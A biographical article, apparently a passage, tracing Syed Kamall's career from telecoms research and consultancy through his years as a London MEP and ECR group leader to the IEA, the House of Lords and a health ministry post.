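# Syed Kamall: a professional biography

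## Education, research and business career before 2005

Syed Salah Kamall, Lord Kamall (born 1967), is a British academic and Conservative politician. He was a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) for London from May 2005 to July 2019. He led the Conservative delegation there in 2013–14 and, from June 2014, the multinational group it belonged to, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). From 2019 to 2021 he was research director of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a London think tank that argues for free markets. He entered the House of Lords in early 2021 as a life peer, whose title is not inherited. According to UK Parliament's *Lord Kamall*, he was a parliamentary under-secretary, the most junior rank of minister, at two departments between September 2021 and October 2022. In 2023–24 he took part in a cross-party select committee's inquiry into AI. Since September 2024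 he has been a shadow minister, speaking for the opposition on health.

### Degrees and doctorate

Kamall grew up in Edmonton, north London, as he described in his first speech in the Lords. He took a Bachelor of Engineering degree at the University of Liverpool and a master's at the London School of Economics. From 1989 to 1991 he was a business systems analyst in the Overseas Department of NatWest, a British high-street bank. His website describes this as an IT job, followed by a return to academic life for his doctorate.

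City University, London, awarded him the doctorate in 1994 for *Management of radical change*, a thesis that follows the Hungarian Telecommunications Company (HTC) from January 1990 to March 1994 as it changed from a state telephone monopoly into a company. Until 1990 a government bureaucracy that paid little attention to customers had run Hungary's telephones, and many people still had no line. HTC had to modernise and extend the network while changing its own structure and commercial purpose, and the country's economy and political system were changing too.

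Kamall began by comparing HTC with British Telecom in the 1980s. He then reviewed the academic literature on managing change and found it inadequate for the case. Most of it was based on studies of gradual change inside firms in western Europe, the United States and other developed countries, and even the changes it called radical were modest compared with those in central and eastern Europe. He kept some of its concepts, including power, culture and uncertainty, and argued that any analysis had to cover at least the individual, the group, and the organisation in relation to its surroundings. He considered using systems thinking and chaos theory to connect these concepts, but chose a dialectic approach, which explains change through the conflict of opposing forces. He used the resulting framework to explain what had happened at HTC and to suggest ways of dealing with its remaining problems.

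He offered the framework to managers elsewhere as a "tool kit" for understanding change, and did not present it as a guide to running a company day to day. This was sensible, because four years at one company could hardly test a framework, even if they illustrated it. Further cases would be needed to show whether the lessons of HTC applied to other firms in the region.

### Research on telecommunications companies

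Kamall was a management fellow at the University of Bath School of Management from 1994 to 1996, then a research fellow at the University of Leeds's Centre for International Business until 1997. The Leeds post was a fellowship of the Economic and Social Research Council, the public funder of British social science.

Kamall's staff profile at St Mary's University, where he became a professor in 2019, lists four publications from 1996. Two are pieces of two or three pages in management journals. The most substantial is "European multinational activity in telecommunications services in the Peoples' Republic of China ...", a 27-page article in *Management International Review*. He wrote it with Jeremy Clegg, a specialist in international business at Leeds, and Mary Leung. The three returned to the subject in "European multinational strategy in telecommunications services in China" (1998), a chapter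 in a book on European trade and investment in the country.

In 1998, Clegg and Kamall published an article on the European telecommunications industry in *Transnational Corporations*, a refereed journal of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). They asked why telephone companies, which had mostly been national monopolies until the early 1990s, were expanding abroad, and how they could enter foreign markets. They reviewed theories of international business in light of the European Union's opening of its telecommunications markets, using figures from the International Telecommunication Union on the growth of networks.

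Clegg and Kamall's central argument was that conventional telephone services, unlike manufactured goods, could not be exported to any great extent, because operators had to serve customers where they were. They concluded that such operators had little option but foreign direct investment, which meant owning or building a business in the country concerned, and that competition in telecommunications could therefore become fully effective only through investment, not trade. Newer firms selling specialised services over other companies' networks had more ways to enter foreign markets, and large operators were also forming global alliances to serve multinational clients.

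The growth of Europe's telephone networks made the market worth entering. The number of main telephone lines in the EU grew by 42 per cent between 1986 and 1995, against 35 per cent in the United States, and in Portugal it more than doubled. Mobile telephones rose from almost nothing to 10.6 per cent of the EU's total capacity over the same period, though the American share had reached 17 per cent. Clegg and Kamall acknowledged that line counts are a rough guide to a market, since they measure capacity rather than revenue, and that they had no comparable revenue data.

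Kamall and Clegg were also cautious about the law. Most member states were due to open their markets to full competition on 1 January 1998, but each still had an established operator with a very large share. They thought the success of liberalisation would depend on strong national regulators, a notable view given that Kamall later directed research at a free-market think tank.

Kamall's book *Telecommunications Policy* covered the same European programme. Cartermill International published the 150-page book in July 1996, eighteen months before the EU's deadline, in a series of briefings on European Union policy. It updated a 1994 reference volume by Steven Roberts for students and professionals. The book was useful preparation for a future MEP, and others cited it as his credential when introducing him as a candidate for the European Parliament.

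### Consultancy

In 1997 Kamall left academic employment for Omega Partners, a London consultancy, where he was a consultant and associate director until 2001. The author's note to his article with Clegg listed him in August 1998 as a senior strategy consultant and former Leeds fellow. From 2001 to 2005 he worked through SSK Consulting, advising businesses on strategy, marketing and dealings with government. In 2003 he also set up a recruitment firm that specialised in diversity, which explains why his website describes him as a former "diversity consultant".

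Leeds University Business School made Kamall a visiting fellow in 2004. He lectured there to MBA students on international business and strategy and supervised doctoral research. He also co-founded the Global Business Research Institute, which SourceWatch's *Syed Kamall* describes as an educational body that explained globalisation and its consequences to business executives, journalists and civil servants.

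### Party work and the first two candidacies

Kamall joined the Conservative Party in 1987, before he held any of these jobs. His local party posts included chairman of Stockwell ward in south London and, later, of Eccleston ward in Westminster. He was also honorary secretary of Bath's Conservative Political Centre, part of the party's network of discussion groups, presumably during his fellowship at the university there.

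His first large contest was the May 2000 election to the new London Assembly, which scrutinises the capital's mayor. Fourteen of its members represent constituencies, and London Elects' *Results factsheet 2000* (2022) explains that the candidate with the most votes in each one wins. Kamall stood in City & East. The Independent's *London results* (2000) lists John Biggs as the winner for Labour with 45,387 votes, or 45.9 per cent. Kamall came second with 19,266, or 19.5 per cent, 966 votes ahead of the Liberal Democrat. Fewer than one in four electors in the constituency voted.

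The newspaper calculated a swing of 8.5 points from Labour to the Conservatives since the 1997 general election, which makes the result look better for Kamall than it was. The Conservative share rose by less than 1.5 points, from 18.1 per cent. Nearly all of the swing came from the fall in Labour's share from 61.7 per cent, in an election with a much lower turnout and a different choice of parties.

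In June 2001 he stood as the Conservative candidate for the House of Commons in West Ham, a safe Labour seat inside the area he had contested the year before. Tony Banks, the sitting MP, held the seat.

### From fourth on the list to a seat

A London Conservative had better odds in European elections, because the whole city was one region with nine seats and a party with a quarter of the vote could expect to win several. People voted for a party, and each party ranked its candidates in advance. The Conservatives ranked Kamall fourth for the election of 10 June 2004.

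The count awarded seats one at a time. At each step the returning officer, the official in charge of the election, divided each party's total by one more than the number of seats it already held, and the party with the largest result took the next seat. Richmond Council's *Notice of Result* (2005) gives the sequence for London:

| Seat | Party | Votes at that stage | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conservative | 504,941 | Theresa Villiers |
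| 2 | Labour | 466,584 | Claude Moraes |
| 3 | Liberal Democrat | 288,790 | Sarah Ludford |
| 4 | Conservative | 252,470.5 | John Bowis |
| 5 | Labour | 233,292 | Mary Honeyball |
| 6 | UK Independence Party | 232,633 | Gerard Batten |
| 7 | Conservative | 168,313.7 | Charles Tannock |
| 8 | Green | 158,986 | Jean Lambert |
| 9 | Labour | 155,528 | Robert Evans |

Kamall was not elected. A quarter of the Conservative vote was 126,235, well below the figure that won Labour the ninth seat. If the other parties' votes had stayed the same, the Conservatives would have needed about 117,000 more to elect him. If there had been a tenth seat, it would have gone to the Liberal Democrats.

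His place on the list was still notable because the party had ranked him, a newcomer, above two sitting MEPs. Agence Europe's *United Kingdom* (2004), the news agency's polling-day guide to the candidates, described him as a "consultant and author of a book on EU telecommunications policy". Below him were Richard Balfe, an MEP since 1979, and Ian Twinn, who had taken over another member's seat in September 2003. All three lost in June 2004, so the order did not affect the result.

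Theresa Villiers, the first name on the list, won a seat in the House of Commons at the general election of 5 May 2005. She could not also remain an MEP, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 25 June and 23 September 2002* (2002) had barred MEPs from sitting in a national parliament from the 2004 elections onwards. The decision allowed a temporary exception for British politicians who had held both offices during the previous European term, but Villiers had not been an MP then.

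British law filled such a gap without a new vote. Under *The European Parliamentary Elections Regulations 2004*, the government notified the region's returning officer, who looked for the highest name on the departing member's party list, leaving out anyone who had died or already had a seat. That person had to state in writing that he or she was willing and able to serve, and provide a certificate from the party's nominating officer agreeing to the appointment. If either document failed to arrive, the returning officer moved to the next name. A by-election followed only if the list ran out or the departing member had stood as an individual.

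The certificate gave the party a veto, so Kamall's fourth place was a strong claim to the seat but not a guarantee. With Villiers gone and Bowis and Tannock already in the European Parliament, Kamall was the first remaining candidate, and he took the seat. Some summaries date his membership from 5 May 2005, the day of the general election. MDWiki's *List of members of the European Parliament for the United Kingdom (2004–2009)* dates Villiers's resignation to 11 May. If that is correct, 5 May is too early, because there was no vacancy until she resigned.

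## Member of the European Parliament and leader of the ECR group, 2005–2019

### Committees and the report on trade in services

Kamall worked mostly on finance and trade during his fourteen years in the European Parliament. He served on the committees for economic and monetary affairs, international trade and legal affairs. In his November 2016 biography, he said he aimed to protect the City of London from over-regulation and promote "open trade". Until 2009, he and the other British Conservatives sat in a joint group with the European People's Party (EPP), the main alliance of centre-right parties.

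A committee appointed Kamall rapporteur for a 2008 report on trade in services such as banking, telecommunications and water supply. As rapporteur, he wrote the draft and steered it to a vote. The report had no legal force, but MEPs used it to tell the European Commission what they wanted from trade negotiations, including the Doha Round of world trade talks.

The trade committee adopted his draft on 24 June 2008. He gave evidence to a visiting House of Lords committee the same day, and the transcript, *Select Committee on European Union Minutes of Evidence* (2008), shows how far his views went beyond his colleagues'. He wanted poorer countries to open their financial markets so that entrepreneurs could borrow from someone other than a state monopoly or a bank with friends in the ruling elite. He gave the example of Uganda, which he had visited the previous November and where the authorities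 had gradually licensed more banks. He also saw no reason to keep out properly regulated private water companies where the state could not supply clean water. The Socialist MEP following the report for her group had told him that she did not see how such companies could supply it.

Kamall put much of the blame for the lack of progress on the EU, which he thought was demanding access to services markets while protecting its own farmers. He once asked an EU negotiator why the EU did not simply concede more on agriculture, and the negotiator replied that it would lose its bargaining chips. He also criticised the EU's agreement with a group of Caribbean states for preventing them from limiting foreign ownership. He did not object to full foreign ownership, but thought countries would open their markets more willingly if they could do it in their own way.

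The full Parliament softened Kamall's resolution and adopted it in September by 525 votes to 77, with 7 abstentions. In the committee's version, according to the European Parliament's *Trade in services* (2008), services were the "backbone" of every economy and liberalisation was important "particularly" for developing countries. In the Parliament's summary of the final version, services played "an important role" and wider market access was important for developing countries "also". MEPs recognised each state's right to regulate its public services and said that developing countries should decide how far and how fast to liberalise. Kamall had told the Lords something similar about letting countries choose their own pace.

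### Financial laws and trade agreements

Most of his later legislative work was as a shadow rapporteur, the MEP who follows a report for one political group and negotiates the group's position with the rapporteur. Parltrack's *35 Shadow reports of Syed KAMALL*, a list compiled from parliamentary records, includes 26 reports from the economic committee and seven from the trade committee. Some of these reports share a subject, and four concern the EU's two agreements with Singapore. The financial files covered venture capital, money market funds, shadow banking and the losses banks must be able to absorb before they fail.

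He proposed 14 amendments to the resolution that accompanied the Parliament's vote on the EU–Japan trade agreement. Parltrack's *Activities of Syed KAMALL related to 2018/0091M(NLE)* shows that he wanted MEPs to state that the agreement would increase export opportunities for European businesses, and to cite a Commission plan for making the sustainable development chapters of trade agreements more effective. These were modest changes, but MEPs could not amend the agreement itself, only accept or reject it. They approved it in December 2018 by 474 votes to 152.

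He submitted 32 amendments to a 2018 proposal on what investment firms should disclose about sustainability. One, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Syed KAMALL related to 2018/0179(COD)*, described markets "led by their end-investors" providing the information people needed to compare investments. The regulation that MEPs and national governments agreed in 2019 relied more on compulsion, with detailed disclosure duties for fund managers and financial advisers.

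### The telecoms package

His most disputed legislative work was on the telecoms package, a set of laws the Commission proposed in November 2007 to revise the rules for telephone and internet companies. Kamall drafted the civil liberties committee's opinion on one part of the package, but the dispute was over amendments he proposed to another part, which covered users' rights and privacy. Campaigners feared that MEPs were preparing the way for "three strikes", a French plan to disconnect people repeatedly accused of illegal downloading.

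The amendment that drew most criticism concerned traffic data, the records that networks generate when they carry a communication. According to the text in Parltrack's *Activities of Syed KAMALL related to 2007/0248(COD)*, "any natural or legal person" could process such data, but only as far as strictly necessary to protect the security of a network, a service or a user's equipment.

The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net objected that this would let companies interfere with people's communications without their consent. In *Telecoms-Package Compromise-Amendments ITRE-IMCO 7th-July*, it argued that "security" could be read to include the software locks that stop people copying films and music. It also attributed the amendment to the BSA, a software industry lobby, but gave no evidence. EDRi's *The telecom package debated by the European Parliament* (2008) quotes the European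 Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, as warning that adopting all the disputed amendments would lead to "increased monitoring of Internet users' activities". La Quadrature du Net (2008) told a meeting that September that he had also pointed out that companies could already process traffic data for security if they respected users' privacy, which left little reason for such a broad new permission.

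The campaigners were less convincing about a second amendment. EU law already stopped governments from requiring technical features in equipment if this could obstruct its sale across the single market. Kamall wanted to specify that the ban included features for "detecting, intercepting or preventing infringement of intellectual property rights". La Quadrature du Net thought this would allow compulsory anti-piracy technology, because governments could still impose features that did not obstruct trade. But the law already let them do that, and Kamall's addition made the ban more explicit.

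The civil liberties committee adopted both amendments in June 2008, according to La Quadrature du Net's *2008 Telecoms Package*. But in July, Socialist and Green members of the internal market committee, which led on this part of the package, refused to support the traffic-data clause, according to EDRi's *Vote in the EP committees on the Telecom Package* (2008). That committee's rapporteur, the British Conservative Malcolm Harbour, called the campaigners' interpretation of the package "alarmist and scare-mongering" and said it was meant to improve consumers' rights. His defence concerned copyright enforcement and did not answer the privacy objection. The final directive of 2009 mentions processing for security only in its preamble, which refers to general data protection law.

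That September, Kamall voted for a proposal to protect internet users' rights, which does not fit the picture of an MEP working for the copyright industry. The proposal, by the Swedish left-wing MEP Eva-Britt Svensson, said that no restriction on internet users should infringe their fundamental rights and that any penalty should be proportionate. Monica Horten, a researcher who followed the package closely, recorded in *European Parliament votes against 3-strikes* (2008) that Kamall supported it, while Harbour and almost all the rest of their group voted against. It passed by 346 to 312.

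The following spring he was accused of copying amendments from the American telephone company AT&T. One removed a sentence telling regulators to protect access to particular content and applications where competition was weak, and said only that companies should inform customers of "any relevant limitations" on their service. In *Six MEPs table AT&T's Internet-limiting proposals* (2009), Horten printed this amendment beside an AT&T lobbying document that read "any relevant restrictions and/or limitations" and was otherwise almost the same. This is strong evidence that Kamall used the company's draft. He also proposed that regulators should be able to set minimum standards to "address unjustified degradation" of service, whereas the existing draft had aimed to prevent degradation. Four other MEPs proposed identical wording.

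The written justification for this change was that competition and clear information would penalise companies that unduly restricted their customers, so regulators should act only against observed harm. Kamall may well have held this view independently, but AT&T, itself a network company, had supplied the words he used to ask for lighter regulation of such companies.

### Leader of the Conservative MEPs and of the ECR group

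The Conservative MEPs chose Kamall to replace Richard Ashworth as their leader on 19 November 2013. As head of the national delegation, he was responsible for the party's position in Brussels and for its MEPs' part in the May 2014 European election. The ECR group was led by Martin Callanan, who had led the British delegation before he became group leader in December 2011, as HuffPost UK reported at the time.

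Kamall comfortably kept his seat in 2014. Wandsworth Council's *2014 European Parliament election results* (2014) lists him second among the eight members elected for London, two of whom were Conservatives. Callanan, who represented North East England, lost his seat, and the ECR group elected Kamall to succeed him as chair on 12 June. Lewis (2014), in *Syed Kamall elected as chair of ECR group*, reported that Kamall wanted a "more decentralised and flexible EU" that concentrated on economic reform and open markets.

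In *The ECR is stronger than ever* (2014), a letter to readers of the website ConservativeHome, Kamall said that his election as group leader had come "rather unexpectedly". He now represented 70 MEPs from 15 countries, only 19 of them British Conservatives. He led both the group and the British Conservative delegation for five months, then gave up the delegation to concentrate on the group. Ashley Fox was elected to succeed him as delegation leader on 25 November, according to Agence Europe's *Ashley Fox becomes Tory leader in Brussels* (2014).

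A group leader speaks for the group in major debates, negotiates with other groups over votes and senior posts, and meets with the other leaders and the Parliament's president to set its agenda. Kamall's first important decision was whether to support Jean-Claude Juncker, a former prime minister of Luxembourg, for president of the European Commission. Juncker's claim rested on a new practice in which each European party named a candidate before the election and the winning party's candidate expected the job. Kamall called this "a very tenuous interpretation of the Lisbon Treaty" in remarks published by EU Reporter.

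Kamall also objected to Juncker's politics. Juncker had told MEPs he was committed to "more Europe", which Kamall blamed for economic stagnation and public disenchantment. The ECR group questioned Juncker on 9 July. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Dods EU Post-Elections Alert* (2014), Kamall said afterwards that the group could work with Juncker in many areas but would not vote for him. Juncker won with 422 votes, 46 more than he needed.

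The group had more influence in January 2017, when MEPs elected the Parliament's president. The EPP's candidate, the Italian conservative Antonio Tajani, had made an agreement with the liberal group, but Kamall's group refused to join the agreement. It backed Tajani only after he promised to act as a neutral speaker and not "as a Prime Minister figure", as Kamall put it in the ECR Group's *Kamall congratulates Tajani on his election*. Tajani won by 351 votes to 282, a margin about the size of the ECR group.

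Kamall led the group alone until 2017, when Ryszard Legutko of Poland's Law and Justice party became co-chairman. Kamall's official biography lists him as co-chair from June 2014 to 1 July 2019, but that title applies only to the last two years.

### Parties to the group's right

In a letter to ConservativeHome, Kamall celebrated the group's rise to third largest in the Parliament, ahead of the liberals, after some had predicted its collapse. The ECR had 70 MEPs to the liberals' 67, a lead that depended on new members from the nationalist right. The Danish People's Party, which had previously sat in the same group as the UK Independence Party (UKIP), brought four MEPs, and the Finns Party brought two. Without those six, the ECR would have come fourth.

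Both parties campaigned against immigration, and critics accused the Conservatives of making them respectable in order to gain more MEPs for the group. Kamall said the group's parties shared general principles about the future of Europe and gained from their different perspectives. His letter did not discuss either party's views on immigration, but it did distinguish the group from UKIP, whose MEPs he accused of obstructing negotiations "for the sake of it". He said his own MEPs would try to amend or block bad laws. The group had admitted both parties in early June, before he became its leader, although he already headed its British delegation.

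The German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) joined the ECR group on the day Kamall was elected its leader. Bernd Lucke, an economist who mainly campaigned against the euro, then led the AfD's seven MEPs. David Cameron, the British prime minister, opposed their admission because he did not want to offend Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, but the group accepted them in a secret ballot, reportedly by 29 votes to 26.

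In July 2015 Lucke lost control of the AfD to a faction more concerned with immigration. He and four other MEPs left the party but stayed in the ECR group. Early in 2016 two leading AfD figures, including the MEP Beatrix von Storch, suggested that border police could use firearms against migrants. The party was also forming ties with Austria's far-right Freedom Party. On 8 March the ECR's governing bureau asked the two remaining AfD members, von Storch and Marcus Pretzell, to leave by the end of the month. Von Storch joined another group in April, and the ECR expelled Pretzell a few days later.

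This supports the defence that the group enforced its limits, but it also supports the critics, because the bureau acted eight months after the AfD's change of direction became clear, and when the group stood to lose only two MEPs.

The admission of the Sweden Democrats in July 2018 was harder to defend on the grounds used in 2014. Some of the party's founders in 1988 had come from the neo-Nazi movement, and critics thought no British Conservative should sit with it. Supporters of the admission said the party had since reformed and expelled members with extreme views. The party brought only two MEPs, and the ECR was already the third-largest group in the Parliament. But the British Conservatives expected to leave the Parliament within a year, and the group would need new members to replace them.

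### The mayoral contest and Brexit

Kamall had shown an interest in British office before he led the group. In 2006 the Conservative Party put him on its "A-list" of preferred parliamentary candidates, but he did not become an MP. In 2015 he sought the Conservative nomination for Mayor of London. The party chose its candidate in an open primary, in which Londoners who were not party members could pay £1 to vote. Kamall told ConservativeHome in July that he would rather give people a choice and saw no need for a shortlist, but the party drew one up and included him.

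| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zac Goldsmith | 6,514 | 70.6% |
| Syed Kamall | 1,477 | 16.0% |
| Stephen Greenhalgh | 864 | 9.4% |
| Andrew Boff | 372 | 4.0% |

Second place was respectable for a little-known MEP, since Goldsmith was a well-known MP and Greenhalgh was one of the sitting mayor's deputies. But only 9,227 people voted, in a city with more than five million registered voters, so the result is a poor guide to Kamall's standing with Londoners.

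In March 2016 Kamall announced that he would vote to leave the European Union. In 2014 he had wanted Cameron to renegotiate Britain's membership and hold a referendum, and had written that Cameron could "in good faith" recommend staying if the changes were significant. Cameron secured new terms in February 2016 and recommended staying. Kamall's announcement three weeks later put him on the opposite side from his party's leader. He was then head of the Parliament's third largest group, and was campaigning for an exit that would cost him and his British colleagues their seats.

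Syed Kamall's website says he was "the most senior elected British MEP" and an interlocutor between the British and EU negotiators during the withdrawal talks. The first description is reasonable, because the only other British group leader, Nigel Farage of UKIP, led a smaller group. The second is plausible, because Kamall had access to Conservative ministers and regularly met the other group leaders, but it relies on his own account. He was at most an informal go-between, as he had no formal part in the negotiations, and the steering group that the Parliament set up to follow them, led by the Belgian liberal Guy Verhofstadt, had no ECR member.

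### The dispute over Nazism and socialism

In a debate in the Parliament on 24 October 2018, Udo Bullmann, the German leader of the Socialists and Democrats, linked the political right to extremism. Kamall replied that the Nazis were National Socialists and that their ideology was left-wing. According to press reports, he also told the Socialists that the Nazis had wanted the same things as them. MEPs on the left shouted at him, and one called him an idiot.

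Bullmann's party, the Social Democrats, had voted against the 1933 law that gave Hitler dictatorial powers, and the Nazis banned it and imprisoned many of its members. Most historians reject the classification of Nazism as socialist, pointing out that the Nazis left most industry in private hands, destroyed the trade unions and put race, not class, at the centre of their politics. Some free-market writers classify it as socialist because the regime directed so much of the economy.

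Kamall apologised for any offence he had caused. He then complained that Bullmann had issued a press release falsely accusing him of calling the Socialists and Democrats Nazis. He was right that he had not called them Nazis, since his claim was about where Nazism belonged on the political spectrum. But if the press reports were accurate, he had also told them that they shared aims with the Nazis, so it is easy to see why they took it personally.

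### Defeat in 2019

Britain was due to leave the EU on 29 March 2019, when its MEPs would also leave the European Parliament. The government postponed departure after the House of Commons repeatedly rejected its withdrawal agreement, so the country had to take part in the European election of 23 May. Kamall headed the Conservative list in London.

The Conservatives came fifth in London with 177,964 votes, or 7.9 per cent, down from 22.5 per cent five years earlier. The Liberal Democrats took three of London's eight seats, Labour and the new Brexit Party two each, and the Greens one. The last seat went to Lance Forman of the Brexit Party with a figure of 200,128.5, under the same counting method that had kept Kamall out in 2004. The Conservatives would have needed about 22,000 more votes to save Kamall's seat. His term as an MEP and his leadership of the group ended on 1 July.

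## Think tank director, life peer and minister, 2019–2022

### The university chair and the IEA

Kamall started two new jobs about two months after leaving the European Parliament. In September 2019 St Mary's University, a Catholic university in Twickenham, south-west London, appointed him part-time professor of politics and international relations. He taught undergraduates about international organisations and master's students about global governance and social justice. He also appeared at the university's public events, including an evening conversation with Sir Robbie Gibb, Theresa May's former communications director, and an online discussion with Sir Vince Cable, the former Liberal Democrat leader.

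On 4 September he became academic and research director of the IEA. In *IEA announces Prof Syed Kamall as new Academic and Research Director*, the institute said his hiring would help to maintain its academic reputation "in Westminster and beyond". It had released nearly fifty pieces of research in 2018 and appeared in the media more than 5,500 times. The director managed its publications programme and spoke for it in public.

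Kamall's recent experience was mostly in public debate. His profile at St Mary's University lists only one academic publication between 1998 and 2020, an accountancy article with five co-authors. At the IEA he wrote short pieces on trade, party politics and foreign affairs, and an obituary of the conservative philosopher Roger Scruton.

### The pandemic article

On 20 March 2020, three days before Britain's first national lockdown, Kamall published *Some classical liberal thoughts on the coronavirus pandemic*. Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, had just announced £350 billion of loans and grants for businesses and said it was not a time for ideology. Kamall asked whether people who wanted a small state had to abandon their principles to support the package.

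He thought they did not, because classical liberalism already made an exception for emergencies. He quoted the American legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had written that the theory favours limited government in ordinary times but strong controls when life and health are in immediate danger. On bailouts, Kamall set out the view that billionaire owners such as Richard Branson of Virgin should have insured their companies, and that if an airline failed, someone would buy its planes and hire its staff. But he said few if any classical liberals wanted the government to do nothing. Some supported targeted help for viable firms, and for workers who might otherwise go to work while ill.

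He was more worried about civil liberties. Ministers would call any restrictions temporary, but he reminded readers of the economist Milton Friedman's warning that nothing is so permanent as a temporary government programme. He was somewhat encouraged that the government had relaxed planning rules to let pubs and restaurants sell takeaways, which had led people to ask on social media why such rules had ever existed. He also praised volunteers organising help for vulnerable neighbours.

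The article mostly surveys other people's opinions, and its argument depends almost entirely on the exception for emergencies. Kamall did not say how to tell when an emergency was over, or which restrictions would go too far even during one. Classical liberals spent much of the next two years arguing about both questions.

### "Chinese Puzzle"

His longest piece for the IEA was a briefing written with Stephen Davies, a historian who was its head of education. In *Chinese Puzzle*, Davies and Kamall (2020) asked how Western countries should deal with China after the pandemic. They first explained the failure of the previous policy, which had relied on trade and prosperity to make China more liberal and perhaps democratic, as had happened in South Korea. Many of the economic reforms that began in the late 1970s had started with farmers and factory managers, and the Communist Party had approved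 them afterwards. The party strengthened its control by allying itself with changes already under way.

Davies and Kamall acknowledged the detention of at least a million Uighurs and other Muslims in the Xinjiang region, the mishandling of the first Covid-19 outbreak, clashes with India and the new security law in Hong Kong. But they denied that this amounted to a second Cold War, which they thought required at least one power to be spreading its ideology or political system. The Soviet Union had supported a network of foreign parties and imposed governments on its neighbours. They argued that China was looking for "clients" and not "satellites", and that it wanted to write the rules of international trade and finance and be the model that developing countries copied.

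The briefing also drew on Kamall's old field of international business. It compared the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of railways, ports and pipelines abroad, with the reasons companies invest in other countries, such as access to raw materials and technology. It also described the programme as a revival of the tributary system, under which China once organised its relations with surrounding states.

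Davies and Kamall proposed "people's diplomacy" as an alternative to confrontation, an idea from Victorian peace campaigners such as Joseph Sturge and Henry Richard. Private citizens would build contacts across borders, exchange ideas and support dissidents without going through governments. Davies and Kamall argued that military pressure helps authoritarian rulers present themselves as defenders of the nation, whereas private contact separates a people from its rulers. They wanted this to supplement firmer official policy, and accepted that governments might have to restrict sensitive trade.

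Davies and Kamall's warning about confrontation is more convincing than their proposed remedy of private contact. One of their examples was the American abolitionists, but that campaign included John Brown's armed raid on a federal arsenal, and slavery ended only through a civil war. Smuggling books to dissidents in communist Europe is a better precedent, but private contact depends on what the other government will tolerate. Davies and Kamall acknowledged this problem, citing the closure of the Unirule Institute, a Chinese free-market think tank with links to American academics.

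They also based their account of China's aims partly on a 2019 white paper in which the government promised that the country would "never seek hegemony". They thought this fitted China's history of not seeking direct rule over remote regions or large non-Han populations. Xinjiang is an obvious problem for that claim, since a Chinese empire conquered it in the eighteenth century and Han Chinese are still a minority there.

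### The peerage and the end of the directorship

On 22 December 2020 the government announced that Kamall would become a life peer and take the Conservative whip. His party loyalties had not stopped the IEA from hiring him soon after he ceased to be a Conservative MEP. But the IEA is a registered educational charity that describes itself as independent of any political party, and its chairman, Neil Record, said the appointment was incompatible with a full-time role leading its research.

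Kamall agreed, saying in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Syed Kamall appointed to House of Lords* that taking any party's whip raised "potential or perceived conflicts of interests" with the institute's independence. He gave notice that he would resign once the institute found a successor, and began discussing what other role he could have there.

The search took seven months. Balliol College's *IEA appointment for Dr James Forder* (2021) announced on 26 July that Forder, who taught political economy at the Oxford college, would become academic and research director while continuing his work at Balliol. Kamall had kept writing for the institute in the meantime. The IEA's list of his articles includes one from April 2021 on a possible trade agreement with India and one from May supporting free trade with Australia. The government was pursuing both agreements, and Kamall was by then sitting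 on the government benches in the Lords, so the overlap he had resigned to avoid did briefly occur.

The Gazette's *Crown Office* (2021) shows that the Queen made Kamall a peer on 28 January 2021 by letters patent, a formal document conferring the title. He became Baron Kamall, of Edmonton in the London Borough of Enfield. His government biography gives the date as 11 February, but Twickenham Nub News' *St Mary's University professor joins the House of Lords* (2021) reported that this was the date of his introduction, the ceremony at which a new peer takes his seat. One of the two existing members who accompanied him was Lord Callanan, whom he had succeeded as leader of the ECR group.

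The official list of new peers suggests that Kamall received his peerage for his time in the European Parliament. The London Gazette (2021) described him as a former MEP and Conservative leader there and did not mention the IEA, although it described Dean Godson, another new peer, as director of the think tank Policy Exchange.

### The first speech

Kamall made his first speech on 23 March 2021. According to Parallel Parliament's *Renewables Obligation (Amendment) Order 2021 Debate*, a copy of the official record, he told the House that a friend had called it "an awful long way from Lower Edmonton" for the son of an immigrant bus driver. He joked that three such sons had now come along at once in British politics, along with him Sajid Javid, a former Conservative chancellor, and Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London. His father, who had died a few months earlier, used to tell the family that there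 was no limit to what they could achieve through hard work and belief in God and themselves, but that they should also help people less fortunate.

His choice of title came from a story about his mother. When he failed to get into the local grammar school despite good grades, she took him to see their Labour MP, Ted Graham. Graham asked what he wanted to be when he grew up, and Kamall replied, "I want your job." Graham helped him get into the school and later entered the Lords as Lord Graham of Edmonton. Kamall said he hoped to earn the same respect there.

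The debate concerned a subsidy scheme for renewable electricity. Suppliers had to present certificates showing that they had supported renewable generation, or pay instead. If a supplier failed to pay and the total shortfall passed a threshold, other suppliers had to make up the difference. The government wanted to change the threshold, and Kamall thought a review made sense because the threshold dated from 2005.

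But he also used the debate to question such schemes in general. He argued that without a market, a "central planner" had to guess at the right balance between generators, suppliers and consumers, and that higher prices could hurt the poorest customers. He hoped renewable power would soon be cheap enough to compete without certificates or thresholds. Better batteries would let communities generate and store their own electricity, and renewable power could also produce hydrogen for transport. New peers traditionally avoid controversy in their first speech, and Kamall supported the government's order while making clear that he would prefer to do without the scheme.

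### Health minister

Boris Johnson, the prime minister, made Kamall a parliamentary under-secretary at the Department of Health and Social Care on 17 September 2021, seven months after Kamall took his seat in the Lords. He was responsible for technology, innovation and life sciences. He left the Lords COVID-19 Committee, which he had joined in June, and took unpaid leave from St Mary's.

He spoke in the Lords on much more than these, because most health ministers sit in the Commons and someone has to answer for the department in the Lords. Parallel Parliament's *338 Lord Kamall debates involving the Department of Health and Social Care* includes the last stage of the Down Syndrome Bill in April 2022 and an order on dispensing errors by hospital pharmacies in May. His largest task was the Health and Care Bill, which reorganised the National Health Service (NHS) in England around regional boards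 responsible for planning services and gave the health secretary more power over it.

### The dispute over staff numbers

The most persistent argument was about whether the government should publish forecasts of how many staff the NHS and social care would need. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 28 Lord Kamall contributions to the Health and Care Act 2022*, Kamall called the workforce one of the biggest challenges facing the NHS. The bill would make the health secretary report on the workforce every five years. He said the government had also asked the NHS for a 15-year framework for workforce planning and was on course to provide 50,000 more nurses by March 2024.

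However, the report only had to describe the system for assessing and meeting staffing needs. The Royal College of Physicians' *Stronger workforce planning in the Health and Care Bill* (2022) pointed out that the report did not have to contain numbers. Baroness Cumberlege, a Conservative peer and former health minister, proposed an amendment requiring figures and later offered a milder version. Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill* gives the text of both.

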